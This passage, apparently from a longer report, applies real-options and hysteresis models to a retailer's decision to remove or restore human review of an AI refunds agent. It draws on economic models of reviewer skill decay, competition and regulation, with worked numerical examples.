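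The two-date refund example shows how the options trade off. Let the cost of removing review next year differ from this year's 100, and let the retailer recover part of its outlay if it changes its mind. As long as it could recover at least 55 (with less on offer it would keep the system even after bad news), it should remove review now if

amount recoverable next year + cost of removing review next year ≥ 198

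If the cost will still be 100 next year, the retailer must be able to recover 98 to justify acting now. If the cost is about to rise to 120, recovering 78 is enough. If it is about to rise to 143, the retailer should act now even if it could recover nothing. The cost might rise because of a new agreement on severance pay or the end of a supplier's introductory price. A regulator could also raise it by announcing strict approval requirements for new unreviewed systems but exempting those already running, which would encourage firms to remove review before the rule took effect.

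Dixit and Pindyck let the cost rise steadily over time. Under their formula, if a firm can never undo an investment, volatility is 30 percent and the interest rate is 10 percent, the value must be 1.93 times the cost when the cost is constant. If the cost rises by 10 percent a year, the multiple drops to 1.45. They note that costs might also fall as technology improves, and a fall of 10 percent a year would raise the multiple to 2.71. Tools for testing agents are probably getting cheaper, so falling costs may be a reason for many firms to wait.

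Being able to restore review also limits how much bad news matters. If the retailer can restore review for 30, it will do so whether it expects to lose 5 a year or 50, and it loses 30 either way. Once the expected losses are large enough to justify restoring review, their size has no effect on the retailer's first decision. Abel and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks principle", since only news that is neither too good nor too bad affects the incentive to invest. It amends Bernanke's rule, under which the severity of bad news always matters because the firm cannot escape the losses. A retailer that wrongly believes restoration is cheap will therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

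Greater uncertainty raises the value of both options, so Abel and colleagues found no general answer to whether uncertainty delays investment. Delay seems more likely for human review, because a firm can usually remove review later and can recover little of what it spent.

### Delays before the change takes effect

In Dixit's model, a firm starts earning as soon as it decides to enter a market. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) added a lag between the decision and the first revenue. A lag makes waiting less attractive, because a firm that is still waiting when prices rise will miss several years of high profits before it can start. A firm that decides early also limits its losses, because it can leave immediately if prices have collapsed by the end of the lag. With a long enough lag, more uncertainty can therefore hasten investment.

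Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that this could happen at ordinary levels of uncertainty, but Sødal found an error that affected all their numerical results. They had confused the volatility of the price with the spread of possible prices at the end of the lag. The table gives some of Sødal's corrected triggers for a firm with an operating cost of 1 a year, an entry cost of 1, free exit and an interest rate of 2.5 percent. A firm that ignored uncertainty would enter at a price of 1.025.

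| Volatility | Enter, no lag | Leave, no lag | Enter, six-year lag | Leave, six-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.243 | 0.834 | 1.146 | 0.793 |
| 20% | 1.405 | 0.751 | 1.145 | 0.666 |
| 32% | 1.586 | 0.682 | 1.112 | 0.551 |
| 71% | 2.221 | 0.539 | 1.031 | 0.308 |

The lag removes much of the delay, and over this range more uncertainty leads to earlier entry. But the entry trigger never falls below 1.025. Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported a low of 0.960 at a volatility of about 13 percent. Sødal calculated that at this volatility the lag would have to exceed 12 years for the trigger to fall below 1.025.

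Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified the model to give it an exact solution and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when the lag is short. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that in the extreme case where the lag is long and the firm does not discount the future, uncertainty has no effect on when or how much the firm invests.

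Removing review from refunds takes months, so the lag should shorten the usual delay only a little. It might matter more for a hospital or an airline that needs years of testing before a regulator allows an AI system to act alone. The lag also makes a firm slower to leave the market, because returning would take another six years. Similarly, a hospital that had spent years obtaining permission to run without review would be reluctant to give it up.

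Recruiting and training reviewers also takes time. By the same logic, a retailer that needs nine months to restore review has reason to start earlier than one that could restore it overnight, because its losses may grow while it recruits and trains.

### Learning that requires removal

A firm that can learn only by investing has a reason to invest sooner. In the two-date example, if the retailer learned nothing during the year, waiting would be slightly worse than removing review at once.

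Even a small chance of learning something by waiting is enough to reverse the result. Suppose that during the year the retailer either learns whether the saving will be 15 or 5, or learns nothing. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of learning is above 4.4 percent.

A log of reviewers' corrections can easily supply that much information, at least about the agent's errors on present cases.

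Some employees may accept the agent's proposals too readily, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is. The retailer could correct for this by having employees decide a random sample of cases before they see the proposal, with a second person settling any disagreements. The retailer still would not know how customers would behave if they knew no person was checking. For a coding agent, the log would record that an engineer rejected a change, but not the damage the change would have done in a live product.

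The retailer could learn such things by removing review from a few refunds. Suppose it starts with a tenth of all refunds, at a tenth of the full cost, and finds out by next year whether the saving is high or low. The trial is worth 1 on its own, and the chance to extend it after good news is worth 26.6. The total is 27.6, compared with 10 for removing all review now, so the trial is the better choice as long as it adds less than 17.6 in fixed costs. If the retailer could learn the same thing from the log without a trial, waiting is slightly better, at 29.5. Dishonest customers must also be able to find the trial. If the retailer chooses refunds at random and tells nobody, it will learn little about deliberate abuse.

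Tewari similarly distinguishes what firms learn in full production from what they learn in a pilot. In the second row of the earlier table, learning in production would have to raise capability by almost 0.4, instead of 0.2, before deployment matched the pilot. Anyone who claims that a firm must remove review to learn therefore needs to identify something important that the firm could not learn from the log or a small trial.

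### Rivals who might move first

In the two-date example, the retailer can still remove review next year on the same terms. If a rival could take the opportunity away in the meantime, waiting would be worth 29.5 times the chance that the opportunity remains. Waiting would then be better than acting now only if that chance were above 34 percent.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out how such a race ends when two similar firms can each adopt a new technology. Suppose adopting first is better than adopting second, and one firm plans to adopt at the time it would choose if it had no rival. The other can gain by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first firm a reason to adopt earlier still. This continues until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

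*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) combines this race with the option to wait. In the model, two firms can each pay a sunk cost for a yearly return that fluctuates like Dixit's price. The second to invest waits for its best moment, while the first invests as soon as leading is worth as much as following.

The next table applies their equations to two retailers that can each remove review at a cost of 100, with an interest rate of 10 percent and no trend in the yearly gain. While only one retailer has removed review, it receives the full yearly gain, partly because instant refunds attract customers. Once both have removed it, the first to do so keeps 70 percent of that amount and the second gets 50 percent. The table shows the yearly gain, after losses from errors, at which each retailer removes review. Under the ordinary net present value rule, a retailer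 with no rival would remove review when the yearly gain reached 10.

| Volatility of the gain | One retailer, no rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| 30% | 19.3 | 11.8 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 29.1 | 14.3 | 58.1 |

At a volatility of 30 percent, the threat of a rival closes four-fifths of the gap between 10 and 19.3. If the second retailer stood to gain nothing, the gap would disappear and the first would act at 10. The race speeds up only the first removal. The second retailer acts later than it would without a rival, because its gain is smaller.

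In *Investment, uncertainty and pre-emption*, Mason and Weeds (2010) showed that a lone firm's trigger keeps rising as uncertainty grows, while the first firm's trigger has an upper limit. In the retailers' case the limit is 50. In their earlier paper, they found that more uncertainty can lower the first firm's trigger if that firm benefits when the second one follows. With volatility of 2 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent, a benefit of about 6 percent is enough. A second retailer might provide such a benefit by making customers and insurers more comfortable with unreviewed refunds.

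The race depends on the first firm to cut reviewers taking something from the second. Savings on wages do not create a race, because each retailer keeps its own savings whatever the other does. If wages were the only gain, both retailers in the table would wait for 19.3 at a volatility of 30 percent. Fear of falling behind justifies haste only if removing reviewers early wins customers or secures something scarce, such as a supplier's limited capacity.

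A rival can also make firms more cautious. Weeds (2002) studied two firms considering competing research projects and found that both may wait longer than a single firm would, because the first to start would set off a patent race. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, modelled a race for a single prize in which results arrive after a lag. When the lag is long, investment stops and starts. Some investors stay out because an earlier one may already have succeeded without anyone knowing, and investment resumes once enough time has passed without news of a success.

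Two theoretical results about industries with many firms seem to conflict. Grenadier (2002) found that the value of waiting shrinks quickly as the number of competitors grows. But Caballero and Pindyck (1992), in *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution*, showed that firms in an industry with free entry still wait until current returns are well above the level a static model would require. Good news attracts new entrants, who bring prices down, while bad news does not make existing firms leave. Profits can therefore fall further than they can rise, so a firm needs a high initial return to break even.

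The same could happen among retailers. If agents became more reliable, all of them would remove review, and competition would force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. If agents became less reliable, the retailers that had already removed review would bear the losses. In Caballero and Pindyck's model, only this uncertainty, which all firms share, raises the trigger. Uncertainty about how well the agent will work at one firm has no effect. They call that result extreme because it assumes firms cannot tell in advance which of them will do well.

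### Why nobody wants to restore review first

Suppose two retailers have removed human review and each loses $20,000 a year as a result. If only one restores it, customers who want instant refunds move to the other, and $30,000 a year in profit moves with them.

If both retailers restored review, neither would lose anything, leaving aside the cost of restoration. But a retailer that restores review alone loses $30,000 instead of $20,000. If only its rival restores review, it comes out $10,000 ahead. Each retailer is therefore better off not restoring review, whatever the other does, and both go on losing $20,000. In this case, a rule requiring both to restore review would help them both.

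*Capacity choice under uncertainty in a duopoly with endogenous exit* (Lavrutich, 2015) describes a similar stand-off in a shrinking market. Two firms decide when to leave, and the one that stays longer has the market to itself for a while. For given sizes, a firm always prefers to leave last. The larger firm leaves first because its running costs are higher. By analogy, the retailer losing most to fraud would probably be the first to bring its reviewers back.

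A retailer that restores review stays in business, but it may struggle to win back the customers it lost. Shackleton, Tsekrekos and Wojakowski (2002), in *Strategic entry and market leadership in a two–player real options game*, modelled a market with room for only one of two firms, where either can pay to displace the other. If one firm takes over and the conditions that favoured it then reverse completely, the other still waits to return until it is clearly more profitable than its rival. The wait is longer when entry costs are higher and shorter when the two firms' profits tend to move together.

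Fraud could reverse the incentive to delay, because dishonest customers look for retailers that don't check, and a retailer that restored review might send them to its rivals. The last retailer without review would then suffer the largest losses, so each would want to restore it before the others did. Restoration spreads if dishonest customers who want to avoid inspection affect profits more than honest customers who want speed, and stalls if they affect profits less.

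### Harm to people outside the firm

So far the retailer has counted only its own losses. Suppose that running without review also costs customers $50,000 a year, for instance because the agent wrongly refuses refunds, and that removing and restoring review each cost the retailer $100,000. If the retailer ignores the customers' loss, it removes review when the saving reaches $177,000 and restores it when the saving falls to $59,000. If it had to pay for that loss, it would remove review only at $246,000 and restore it at $95,000.

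The theory of waiting applies to lasting harm as well as to the firm's money. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck considered two kinds of irreversibility. A policy that forces firms to install equipment imposes sunk costs, which is a reason to wait for better information, but pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make retailers bring back their reviewers. Restoration costs 100 and would prevent harm of 10 this year and then either 15 or 5 a year, with equal odds. The regulator will know which by next year. These are the numbers from the retailer's first decision, so waiting is better by 19.5. But if another year without review would also do permanent damage worth more than 19.5 in today's money, the regulator should act now. The damage might be false fraud records that follow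 customers to other shops.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) examined a new technology whose dangers society discovers only over time, and which some industries may be unable to abandon once they depend on it. They found that adoption should be gradual, and that firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. If the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

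The conflict that Pindyck describes arises mainly after firms have removed review. While the reviewers are still there, keeping them requires no new investment, so the sunk cost of removal and the risk of lasting damage are both reasons to delay removing them. A rule that kept reviewers for one more year would cost firms that year's saving but would not commit anyone to keeping them after that.

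## Models of AI deployment in which review is costly to rebuild

In Dixit's model, restoring human review costs the same whether the retailer has done without it for a month or for ten years, which seems unlikely. After a month, the retailer can call its refunds clerks back from their other jobs, but after ten years, nobody in the company may remember how the clerks told honest complaints from fraudulent ones.

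Several recent models of AI deployment are relevant to this problem, but none includes one-off costs for both removing and restoring human review, so the retailer could not take a pair of triggers directly from any of them. Some do describe in detail how people lose the ability to check an AI system, and this can be used to work out how the restoration trigger changes over time.

### Adding people to an AI system that runs alone

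Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* compares four ways to serve a market whose size fluctuates like the price in Dixit's model. People can do all the work, an AI system can do all of it, or the two can divide the tasks. In the fourth, called human in the loop, the AI system does everything and people improve its output, which makes it the closest of the four to human review.

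The firm pays a one-off cost to start and then earns a profit in proportion to demand. In Liu's example, people earn 10 per unit of demand. The AI system earns 10 when its output is good, which happens with probability p, and 5 when it is not, so its average profit is m = 10p + 5(1 − p). Starting with people costs 11, and starting with AI alone costs 3. An idle firm should start once demand reaches

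People only: M(ρ − μ) × 11 ÷ 10

AI alone: M(ρ − μ) × 3 ÷ m

Divided tasks: M(ρ − μ) × [3 + 8(1 − a)²] ÷ [a·m + 10(1 − a)]

Human in the loop: M(ρ − μ) × (3 + θ³/3) ÷ [(1 + θ)m]

Here ρ is the interest rate, μ is the trend growth of demand and *a* is the share of tasks that goes to the AI system. The firm chooses θ, the proportion by which people raise the AI system's profit, and pays θ³/3 for it. M is the extra margin that makes it worthwhile to stop waiting. With interest at 4 percent, growth at 1 percent and volatility at 20 percent, M is 2.46, and Liu's formulas give these starting points:

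| Chance of good AI output | People only | AI alone | Divided tasks | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

Human-in-the-loop deployment has the lowest threshold in every row, and Liu concludes that firms should not rely on AI alone. That conclusion is hard to accept because θ is 2.28 in all three rows, including the last, where p is 1 and the AI system never fails, so reviewers have nothing to correct. In that row, AI alone and people alone each earn 10 per unit of demand, but together they earn 32.8.

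The figure stays at 2.28 because the best θ depends on m multiplied by demand, and a firm with a less reliable AI system waits for proportionally higher demand before it starts. At any level of demand, θ rises with p, so people add more to a reliable AI system than to a less reliable one. The cost formula also favours keeping a human in the loop, because a small improvement costs almost nothing and setting θ to zero is the same as running AI alone. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore never do worse than AI alone, whatever the other numbers are.

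If reviewers could instead only turn bad output into good, perfect review at p = 0.5 would raise the average profit from 7.5 to 10. The human in the loop would then have a lower threshold than AI alone only if review cost less than 1, whereas Liu's firm spends about 4 on it. This limit on the cost of review would fall to 0.16 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1. Liu's result therefore supports employing people who contribute something of their own to the work, but gives the retailer little evidence about employing people who only check it.

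Liu also considers a firm that already runs AI alone and can bring people in later. The firm adds people at an upper threshold and shuts down at a lower one. Liu solves for both thresholds using value matching and smooth pasting, and plots them but does not report their numerical values. A more reliable AI system lowers the upper threshold and narrows the gap between the two. Higher volatility widens the gap, as in Dixit's model.

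Liu's firm brings people in because demand has grown enough to pay for them, whereas the retailer restores review because running without it has become less profitable. Liu's firm knows p from the start, and p never changes, so it cannot react to an AI system that turns out worse than expected. It also cannot go back from a human in the loop to AI alone, so the model has no hysteresis band between the two.

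The shutdown threshold also wrongly includes a sunk cost. The firm in Liu's model shuts down when its value minus the starting cost falls to zero, even though it has already spent that money. Its yearly profit is never negative, so it would stay open if it ignored sunk costs. For the firm that runs AI alone, the main text sets the starting cost at 3, but the appendix's shutdown condition uses 11.

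### Automation that outlasts a crisis

A firm may not have to choose between full review and none. Cha, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk*, let a firm set its level of automation, *a*, anywhere between 0 and 1 in each period. Conditions move between calm, intermediate and stress, and under stress losses arrive in clusters. Changing automation from last period's level, a⁻, costs

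κ₁|a − a⁻| + ½κ₂(a − a⁻)²

Under the first term, every unit of change costs the same amount, κ₁. The firm therefore makes no adjustment, however small, while the marginal gain from moving is below κ₁. Cha and colleagues prove that this term alone produces a band of inaction. They also prove that if a firm automates more under stress and the gain from reversing is below κ₁ when calm returns, automation stays above its ideal calm level for at least one more period.

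The squared term has the opposite effect on small changes. It makes a small first step almost free and a large jump expensive, so the firm starts adjusting at once and spreads the change over several periods.

The simulations include both terms, and gradual adjustment dominates. About 47 percent of a difference in last period's automation carries over into this period's choice. If that rate held, roughly a tenth of the extra automation would remain after three periods. The band of inaction is 0.0196 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, about one step of the grid on which Cha and colleagues computed the solution. They conclude that automation adopted in a crisis need not fully revert, but their results support a weaker claim, that it takes a few periods to revert.

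To restore review, the retailer needs a review screen, a queue and a written policy before the first clerk can start, and these cost nearly as much for one clerk as for ten. These largely fixed costs produce Dixit's wide band. If the retailer could instead bring back one clerk at a time, each at the same modest cost, it would probably restore review in steps. A software company might fall in between, since it could ask engineers to approve only changes to its payment code at first and extend the rule later.

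The model also assumes that automation reduces losses. A firm that is slow to reverse automation therefore has more protection than it needs, whereas a retailer that is slow to restore review has less. Cha and colleagues prove that automation should be at least as high under stress as in calm conditions, but their simulated firm automates about 0.02 less under stress. The paper's stock-market data show that large price movements cluster, but do not include any firm's decision to automate or to stop automating.

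### Reviewers who stop practising

Gan and Gan give the most detailed account of what happens to the reviewers themselves. In their model, people continue to check the work, with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. They study verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated check they usually rely on.

They measure it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to the retailer, the theory starts from the fact that bad refunds look more suspicious than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The clerk stops every refund that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. Gan and Gan fix the cut-off so that the clerk wrongly stops 5 percent of good refunds. (Without such a limit, a clerk could catch every error by stopping everything.) The clerk's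 sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average good refund and the average bad one, in standard deviations of the noise. The share of errors that the clerk detects is

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent limit. The evidence from different sources adds up in squares:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 is what a person without special training can see, K is what trained skill adds, and G is what the checker adds, which drops to zero when the checker fails.

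In Gan and Gan's model, skill fades by 15 percent per period unless the organization renews it through training or by having staff do some of the routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the AI system. The organization minimizes the cost of training and practice plus the harm from missed errors. It foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm, so ignorance and indifference do not affect the result. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, in interruptions averaging about eight periods.

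The next table compares three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each has gone a long time without an interruption when its checker fails.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors detected, checker working | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
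| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Staff with the strong checker miss less than 1 percent of errors while it works and nearly 80 percent when it first fails. People with no special training would miss 87.4 percent.

The organization lets staff skill decline because extra evidence is worth less when there is already plenty of it. For staff with a skill of 2.46, one more unit raises detection from 72.0 to 78.7 percent when the weak checker is working, but only from 99.63 to 99.74 percent when the strong checker is working. The same unit adds 11 percentage points in either organization when the checker is down, but the checker is down only a fifth of the time. An organization with a strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for the extra skill.

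Over a long period, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker, so an organization is right to want the better tool. During interruptions, however, the organization with the strong checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the other.

Detection recovers quickly because rebuilding starts at once and new training takes effect in the next period. By the tenth period, the strong checker's organization is only 6 points behind. A retailer that has removed review altogether might recover more slowly, because its former clerks get no practice and it may need months to recruit before anyone can begin training.

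The result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. Gan and Gan show that this always holds in their model when the permitted rate of false alarms is above 2.28 percent. Under a stricter limit, people who detect fewer than half of the errors can gain more from skill when the checker improves. Even then, a checker that can detect half of the errors without skilled staff reduces the incentive to train. The model leaves out people who defer to the checker and stop looking. Its parameters are illustrative, so the 21.5 percent figure is not a forecast for any workplace. However, studies in medicine and programming have measured losses of skill after people began relying on AI.

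An organization might not notice the decline. Gan and Gan suggest testing staff on cases with planted errors, with the checker switched off. The organization can then calculate d′ from the shares of bad and good cases that staff stop, and track it over time. But for the medium organization, a test with 100 bad and 100 good cases measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. If staff got no practice or training, d′² would fall by only 0.37 in one period, so several periods could pass before a test of that size revealed the loss.

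### What a retraining plan has to cover

A firm might keep few skilled reviewers and plan to train more when it needs them. Gan and Gan work out how large a reserve such a plan requires. Suppose the firm needs a skill level of 1, skill fades by 10 percent per period, and new training first helps four periods after the trouble starts. A firm that begins with exactly 1 has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it falls short in all of them. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start with

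1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

If training took eight periods to help, the firm would need a starting level of 2.09. Training already arranged lowers the requirement, so if trainees worth 0.1 were due to finish in the next period, 1.26 would be enough. A promise to recruit once errors appear would not help with the first four decisions, though a firm that can suspend refunds until help arrives may not need the reserve.

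The firm can also stop more refunds. If staff in the organization with the strong checker are allowed to wrongly stop 20 percent of good cases instead of 5 percent, their detection rate when the checker fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no added skill. The retailer would then delay one in five honest customers during the interruption.

The length of interruptions matters as well as their frequency. If the medium checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, independently from one period to the next, the first unit of skill is always worth 2.46 to the organization. If the same downtime comes in long, rare interruptions, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. A reserve of skill is most useful during long interruptions, but the organization has less incentive to build it beforehand.

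The results so far assume that the organization bears all the harm from missed errors. If it bears only 30 percent, as the retailer might if customers absorbed most of the cost of wrong refusals, it keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46 with the medium checker. It then detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails. With long interruptions, an organization that bears less than 3.4 percent of the harm never invests in skill.

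A regulator could require staff to be able to detect half of the errors at any time without the checker. An organization that bears all the harm would pay nothing extra under this rule with the weak or medium checker, because it already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, its costs would rise by about 15 percent. A firm that bears 30 percent of the harm would pay more under the rule with any of the three checkers. Better automated checks therefore make the rule more expensive to meet, even though they reduce total costs.

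### Why a firm lets its reviewers' skill decline

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates progress in AI into capability, which is how good the output is when the system works, and reliability, which is how often it works. In the model, a firm decides how much work to route through an employee who is less productive than the AI system. Giving the employee more work reduces output now but builds skill that the firm will need if the system fails later.

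Failures also give the employee practice. To keep skill constant, the share of work that passes through the employee must be

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance of failure, γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes and φ is the rate of learning. With the paper's example values, 0.3 for γ and 0.5 for φ, that share is 57 percent when the system fails 45 percent of the time. It rises to 86 percent at a failure rate of 10 percent and 98 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent.

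The firm has the opposite incentive, because it expects to need the skill less often. In the paper's example, the firm expects a failure rate of 35 percent next period and involves its least skilled employees in all of their work. If it expected 30 percent, it would involve nobody. The change is so abrupt partly because wages in the example rise almost in proportion to skill. A more capable AI system has no such effect in a firm whose workers cannot leave, because the quality of the system's output doesn't matter when it is down.

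Singh and colleagues also show that competition for workers can preserve skill, because people prefer jobs where they learn. The firm may then give more of the work to its better employees, whereas without competition it concentrates on the weakest. The model has only two periods, so it cannot represent a slow decline, and it includes no switching cost for changing the division of work.

Even a decision-maker who plans for the long term may adopt AI that doesn't improve long-run output. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models one who looks ahead indefinitely and knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill. In the simplest case, the AI system is equally useful to novices and experts. With a discount rate of 10 percent, skill that adjusts at 30 percent a year and a worker who produces 1 unit of output without AI, the decision-maker adopts the system once its own contribution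 exceeds 0.75 units. Long-run output improves only if that contribution exceeds 1.25 units.

At a contribution of 1, the worker hands over an eighth of the work, and output immediately rises by 11 percent. Output then falls as the worker's skill declines, drops below its original level after about seven years, and settles 1.6 percent below that level. The decision-maker accepts this because the early gains outweigh the discounted later losses.

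An impatient manager automates even more. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years chooses an AI share of 26 percent, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. The worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86 percent under the worker's. A refunds manager who expects to leave before the retailer needs its clerks again has the same reason to neglect them.

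In this model, the firm can reduce AI use at any time at no cost, and skill returns at the same rate it faded. A worker who stopped using AI would regain half of the lost skill in a little over two years. Adjustment is smooth except when AI helps novices much more than experts. In that case, workers who start below a critical skill level rely on AI more and more until their skill is gone, while those who start above it use AI less and reach their full potential. The workers who lost their skill could still recover it by giving up AI, but the decision-maker would not want them to.

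Skilled reviewers must also pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied what it costs a firm to ensure this. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then run the AI system alone and accept occasional failures, put off adopting it, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

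A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose checking a refund carefully takes effort that a clerk values at 50 cents, and the retailer's harshest penalty for carelessness is dismissal after an error gets through. If one refund in 100 is wrong, the clerk will check carefully only if the job is worth at least $50 more to them than their next best one. That figure rises to $500 if one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and to $5,000 if one in 10,000 is. Planting known errors in one of every 100 refunds would bring it back to about $50.

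In the two-trigger model, the yearly saving from removing review includes the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant. This saving grows as the agent improves, which makes removing review more attractive and restoring it less so. The loss of skill matters mainly because it raises the cost of restoring review.

### A restoration cost that grows with time

Suppose the retailer's former clerks lose 15 percent of their remaining skill each year, and rebuilding that skill from nothing would cost $300,000. Bringing the clerks back costs nothing on the day the retailer removes review, but the cost rises as their skill fades. The next table gives the restoration trigger for a removal cost of $100,000, an interest rate of 10 percent and a volatility of 30 percent. Expected error losses are $100,000 a year, as before. In each row, the retailer applies Dixit's equations as if the restoration cost would stay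 at its current level.

| Years without review | Skill lost | Restoration cost | Restoration trigger | Yearly loss at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | 15% | $45,000 | $65,000 | $35,000 |
| 3 | 39% | $116,000 | $57,000 | $43,000 |
| 6 | 62% | $187,000 | $51,000 | $49,000 |
| 10 | 80% | $241,000 | $46,000 | $54,000 |

The retailer brings its reviewers back if the saving falls to $60,000 after one year, but carries on without them if it falls to $60,000 after six years, even though it is losing the same $40,000 a year. The hysteresis band has widened without any change in wages, volatility or the agent.

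A retailer that expected the cost of restoring review to rise would behave differently at first. Suppose it can recall its former clerks for $20,000 while they work elsewhere in the company. They are equally likely to leave at any time and stay for two years on average. Once they leave, restoring review will cost $200,000. While the clerks are still there, the retailer should restore review as soon as the saving from automation falls to $87,000. If it wrongly assumed that they would always be available, it would wait until the saving fell to $68,000. After they leave, it should wait until the saving falls to $50,000. Because it may lose the clerks, the retailer should also wait longer before removing review, until the saving reaches $182,000 instead of $166,000.

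The restoration trigger therefore falls with time in both calculations, but a firm that anticipates the fall has a reason to restore review early, while doing so is still cheap. To do this, it must notice its losses soon after removing review, when it has just stopped recording the agent's errors.

Restoring review is also worth less to the retailer once the clerks' skills have faded. If returning clerks would catch only a third as many errors as they used to, the retailer will wait longer to bring them back, even if the cost of doing so hasn't changed. It may even record a smaller loss from the lack of review, because it is now comparing against worse reviewers.

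Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, asks whether the lost ability might never return. The model concerns people's capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1. Exploration rebuilds it and disuse wears it down:

change in z = η·s·z²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here *s* is the amount of exploration, η is the rate of rebuilding and ρ is the rate of decay (not the interest rate). Exploration falls as people use more AI. Because the rebuilding term contains z², people with little capacity left gain very little from practice. Battu attributes this to learners needing mentors, routines and some existing competence.

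With Battu's example values, people who do not use AI keep a capacity of about 0.95. Once AI use exceeds 58 percent of its maximum, capacity declines toward zero from any starting level. If people then give up AI entirely, capacity recovers only if it is still above 0.046. Below that level it keeps falling, and the firm must invest directly in rebuilding it, for example through apprenticeships, or make practice more effective.

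Even at maximum AI use, a capacity that would fade by 15 percent a year if people never exercised it would take about 31 years to fall from 0.95 to the tipping point of 0.046. The tipping point depends on Battu's assumption that rebuilding gets disproportionately harder as capacity shrinks. Under the reverse assumption, that rebuilding is relatively easiest from a low level, capacity would recover smoothly. The paper doesn't estimate which assumption is right.

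For refunds clerks, the restoration cost probably has a limit, because the retailer can hire people who learned the work elsewhere. It is much harder to hire engineers who already know a particular company's product. Even the retailer's limit depends on what other firms have done. If most retailers removed review in the same few years, few experienced clerks would be left to hire, and a fault in a widely used agent would send all of those retailers looking for them at once.

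## Laboratory experiments on waiting and on giving up

All the triggers so far are for a firm that follows the theory. Outsiders can rarely tell from company records whether real managers follow it, because they don't know what the managers expected when they decided. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and so knows the best time to act.

### Investing too early

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) showed people a project whose value rose and fell at random on a screen. A participant could invest at any moment by paying a fixed cost, C, and would earn the difference between the value and the cost. The project could also vanish without warning, so waiting carried a risk. The best rule is to invest when the value first reaches

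(1 + w) × C

where the premium *w* depends on the trend, the volatility and the chance that the project vanishes.

Sixty-nine people played 80 rounds each. When the optimal premium was low, they invested at close to the right value on average. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, though they did wait longer in conditions that called for it. By the last 20 rounds, they were close to the optimum. An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that participants responded too weakly to differences in volatility. They learned both from missing projects and from investing too soon, but on average they reacted more strongly to missing a project.

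A retailer doesn't get this practice, because it may remove human review from refunds only once or twice in its history. The early rounds are therefore probably a better guide to what it will do than the later ones.

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, added rivals. According to the 2008 working paper by Anderson and colleagues, 72 undergraduates first played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, in which the first to invest took the whole gain. Each participant drew a private cost between 50 and 80. The value of the investment started at 50 and moved by 3 percent five times a second. The next table compares the best threshold at a cost of 65, the middle of the range, with the median value at which people invested.

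| Condition | Best threshold at a cost of 65 | Median value at investment |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, *w* = 0.5 | 97.5 | about 80 |
| Alone, *w* = 0.8 | 117 | about 87 |
| Three rivals, either condition | at most 70 | 66 or 67 |

People playing alone invested too early and gave up much of the value of waiting, but investing early was close to optimal for people with rivals. The participant with the lowest cost invested first in about 80 percent of the contests. Most people seem to have added a fixed margin to their own cost, whereas the theory calls for a smaller margin at higher costs. In simulations, using this shortcut cost participants less than 25 cents per session, so they had little reason to refine it.

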